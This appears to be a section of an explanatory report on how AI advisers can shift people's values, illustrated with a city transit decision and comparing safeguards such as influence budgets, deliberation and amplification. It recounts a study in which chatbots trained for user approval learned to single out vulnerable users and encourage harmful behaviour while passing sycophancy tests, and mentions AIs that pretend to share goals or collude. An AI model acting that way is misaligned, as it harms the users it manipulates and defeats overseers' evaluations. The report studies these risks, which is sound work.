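Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think an AI following this test would often do nothing. They consider some influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and propose limiting it. Under one of their rules, an AI must not increase factual errors that shape what people want, and may help correct them, but the rule doesn't cover moral disagreements. The AI could therefore tell the official that B's commuter score is 85, but couldn't treat w = 0.5 as an error. Other rules require the person to endorse the outcome afterwards,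 and the AI to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

They also set a budget for influence. At each moment, they measure the gap between the person's preferences and what those preferences would have been under some baseline, such as no AI or a human tutor. The sum of these gaps must not exceed a fixed total. A single lasting change can therefore use up the whole budget. Suppose the official would have stayed at w = 0.5 without the AI, but moves to 0.7 after a good discussion and stays there. The gap of 0.2 counts again every month, so a budget of 1 runs out after five months, even though w changed only once. A second limit is supposed to control the speed of change, but its formula limits the size of the gap, so it would also block a slow and carefully considered change.

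A simpler safeguard is to have the council record the weight w before the AI starts, and to use only that value in the AI's score. People could still revise w later without affecting the score. This removes the direct reward for persuasion, but the AI might still influence people by accident, for example through how it words a summary.

### Noticing a change and undoing it

Manipulation can be hard to find because an AI may use it on only a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get approval from simulated users. In one setting, only 2% of users approved when a chatbot encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from the conversation and encouraged their harmful behavior, while mostly giving everyone else suitable advice. Manipulative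 models often scored no worse on tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Filtering the training data with another AI helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would respond this way. But it does show why an average can hide large changes in a few people. If an AI advised 500 officials and raised w by 0.5 for ten of them, the average would rise by only 0.01. To detect this, a city would have to look at changes in individuals, particularly those who rely heavily on the AI.

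An AI instructed to be neutral can still shift people's values for a while. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Those who had a conversation then prioritized personal interests over social ones more than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next task. People's opinions of the AI didn't predict how much they shifted.

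Help with reasoning changed the weights people reported, which is a warning for fixed-goal designs. Even a shift that fades by the next task matters if the official signs a construction contract before then. The official could state w before consulting the AI and again after a break, and sign only if the choice is the same both times.

Keeping the weights fixed for too long has its own danger. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which each person has an AI assistant that learns their values from the past. The assistant pulls its user towards those past values with strength α and updates its picture of the user at rate λ. Meanwhile, changing conditions alter which values work best, and people adapt to them at rate k. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind by

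v(α + λ) / (λk).

With the researchers' standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and k = 0.05), the lag is 40v, compared with 20v for someone the assistant doesn't influence. If the assistant updates its picture of the user five times as fast, the lag falls to 24v. Users in the model may not notice that they are behind, because they trust an assistant that agrees with them.

The result depends on the assumption that conditions determine the best values and that people who adapt are better off. If society were becoming crueller, falling behind would be an advantage, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary. They propose weakening the assistant's pull when a user's values are far from the best ones for the conditions, but this would require someone to know which values are best.

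A city could avoid that problem by giving w an expiry date, so that the council has to confirm or change it every few years. The city also needs to know whether a new version of the AI applies a different weight. Caputo proposes a legal rule specifying when an update to a government AI amounts to a change of policy and so requires a new public process. For the transit AI, engineers could give each version many invented pairs of designs and find the weight at which its choice flips. If the new version's choices implied a different w, the council would have to approve it. The city could also run buses along Design B's route for a year before laying any track.

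### Trade-offs between the approaches

Nobody appears to have tested the main approaches on the same task, so any comparison is rough:

| | Amplification | Training the judges | Deliberation among real people | Serving predicted reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | High, since people must produce many worked examples | Moderate | High for expert-led panels, lower with AI mediation | Unknown, since nobody can build a faithful version |
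| **Speed** | Slow to train, fast to use | Days or weeks | An hour to several months | Fast once built |
| **Checkability** | Good for facts that have an outside test | Good on cases with known answers | People can inspect the process, but no answer key exists | Poor, since nobody can meet the improved person |
| **Exposure to manipulation** | Through the answers the overseer reads | Lower if judges become more discerning | High, since people come prepared to reconsider | Through whoever designs the prediction |
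| **Legitimacy** | Depends on who chose the overseer | Depends on who chose the judges | Strongest if those affected take part | Weak without their consent |
| **Locking in present errors** | Likely for values | Likely for values | Less likely if people can revisit the decision | Least likely if the prediction is right |

Amplification is most attractive when people can check the facts and either agree on the weights or disagree too little to affect the choice. Deliberation is worth the effort when the weights decide the outcome and the people affected haven't had a say. Predicted reflection is better suited to giving advice than to making decisions, because an official can ignore bad advice.

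### Combining deliberation and amplification

The city could deliberate on the weights first and then use amplification for the forecasts. Residents would agree on a range for w, say 0.5 to 1, before any AI predicts which design will win. The AI would then break down the factual questions, as in the earlier transit example, and report the value of w at which the choice flips. If that value were 0.375, every weight in the range would favour B and the city could build it. If it were still 0.75, the residents would have to meet again and narrow the range.

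Setting the range first makes it harder for slanted forecasts to influence the weights. But people may not know how much they care about a poor bus service until they learn what it is like to depend on one, so they need some facts at the start, preferably from a source other than the AI that will make the forecasts.

In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose combining the two tasks in one system. An AI with roughly human abilities learns people's values from their feedback, and developers update it regularly as those values change. A more capable AI, the planner, splits hard tasks into parts for the human-level AI to solve and judge. If residents raised w from 0.5 to 1, developers would update the human-level AI and then use its judgements to help retrain the planner.

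The design only works if good parts add up to a good whole. Mai and colleagues illustrate the risk with an AI booking a restaurant for a group. Asking each person what they like, finding a restaurant that suits everyone and booking a table are all harmless steps. But if the planner books every restaurant that anyone likes before looking for one that suits everyone, the group ends up with many unnecessary reservations. The researchers suggest restricting how the planner can combine steps, or having the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole plan. They haven't tested the design. It also needs a program that can check whether the complete solution is correct, and no such program exists for a transit plan.

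### Whether two methods are safer than one

Combining methods protects against failure only if they fail in different circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together only once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail together, the chance of disaster is still 10%.

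They compare seven alignment methods on seven ways of failing, including high cost, collusion between AIs and an AI that only pretends to share people's goals. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are inexpensive and easy to add to current models, but share almost all their weaknesses. For iterated amplification, their table lists only two weaknesses, its cost and the risk that the model behaves differently in new situations. On this view, amplification would be a valuable addition to the cheaper methods.

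That assessment is probably too favourable. Dung and Mai write that AIs working on different subtasks might also deceive people or collude, which contradicts their table. They also assume that amplification teaches a model its abilities from scratch. Developers who use the method's name today start from an existing language model, which may already have the faults that training from scratch would avoid. But Dung and Mai may also overstate how much human work the method needs. They assume that a person must split every task, whereas in the 2018 experiments a second model learned to do this from a limited number of examples. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

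None of the seven methods is designed to change people's goals, so the analysis doesn't directly cover a combination of deliberation and amplification. The calculation also applies differently to that combination, because deliberation sets the weights and amplification supplies the facts, so neither can back up the other. If each fails independently 10% of the time, at least one fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). The combination can still be better than amplification with badly chosen weights.

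To have a backup, the city needs two checks on the same thing, such as two separate panels that each propose a range for w, so that it can investigate whenever they disagree. But two panels briefed by the same AI could share its mistakes, as copies of one model could, so each panel needs its own briefing materials, written by people who disagree with each other.
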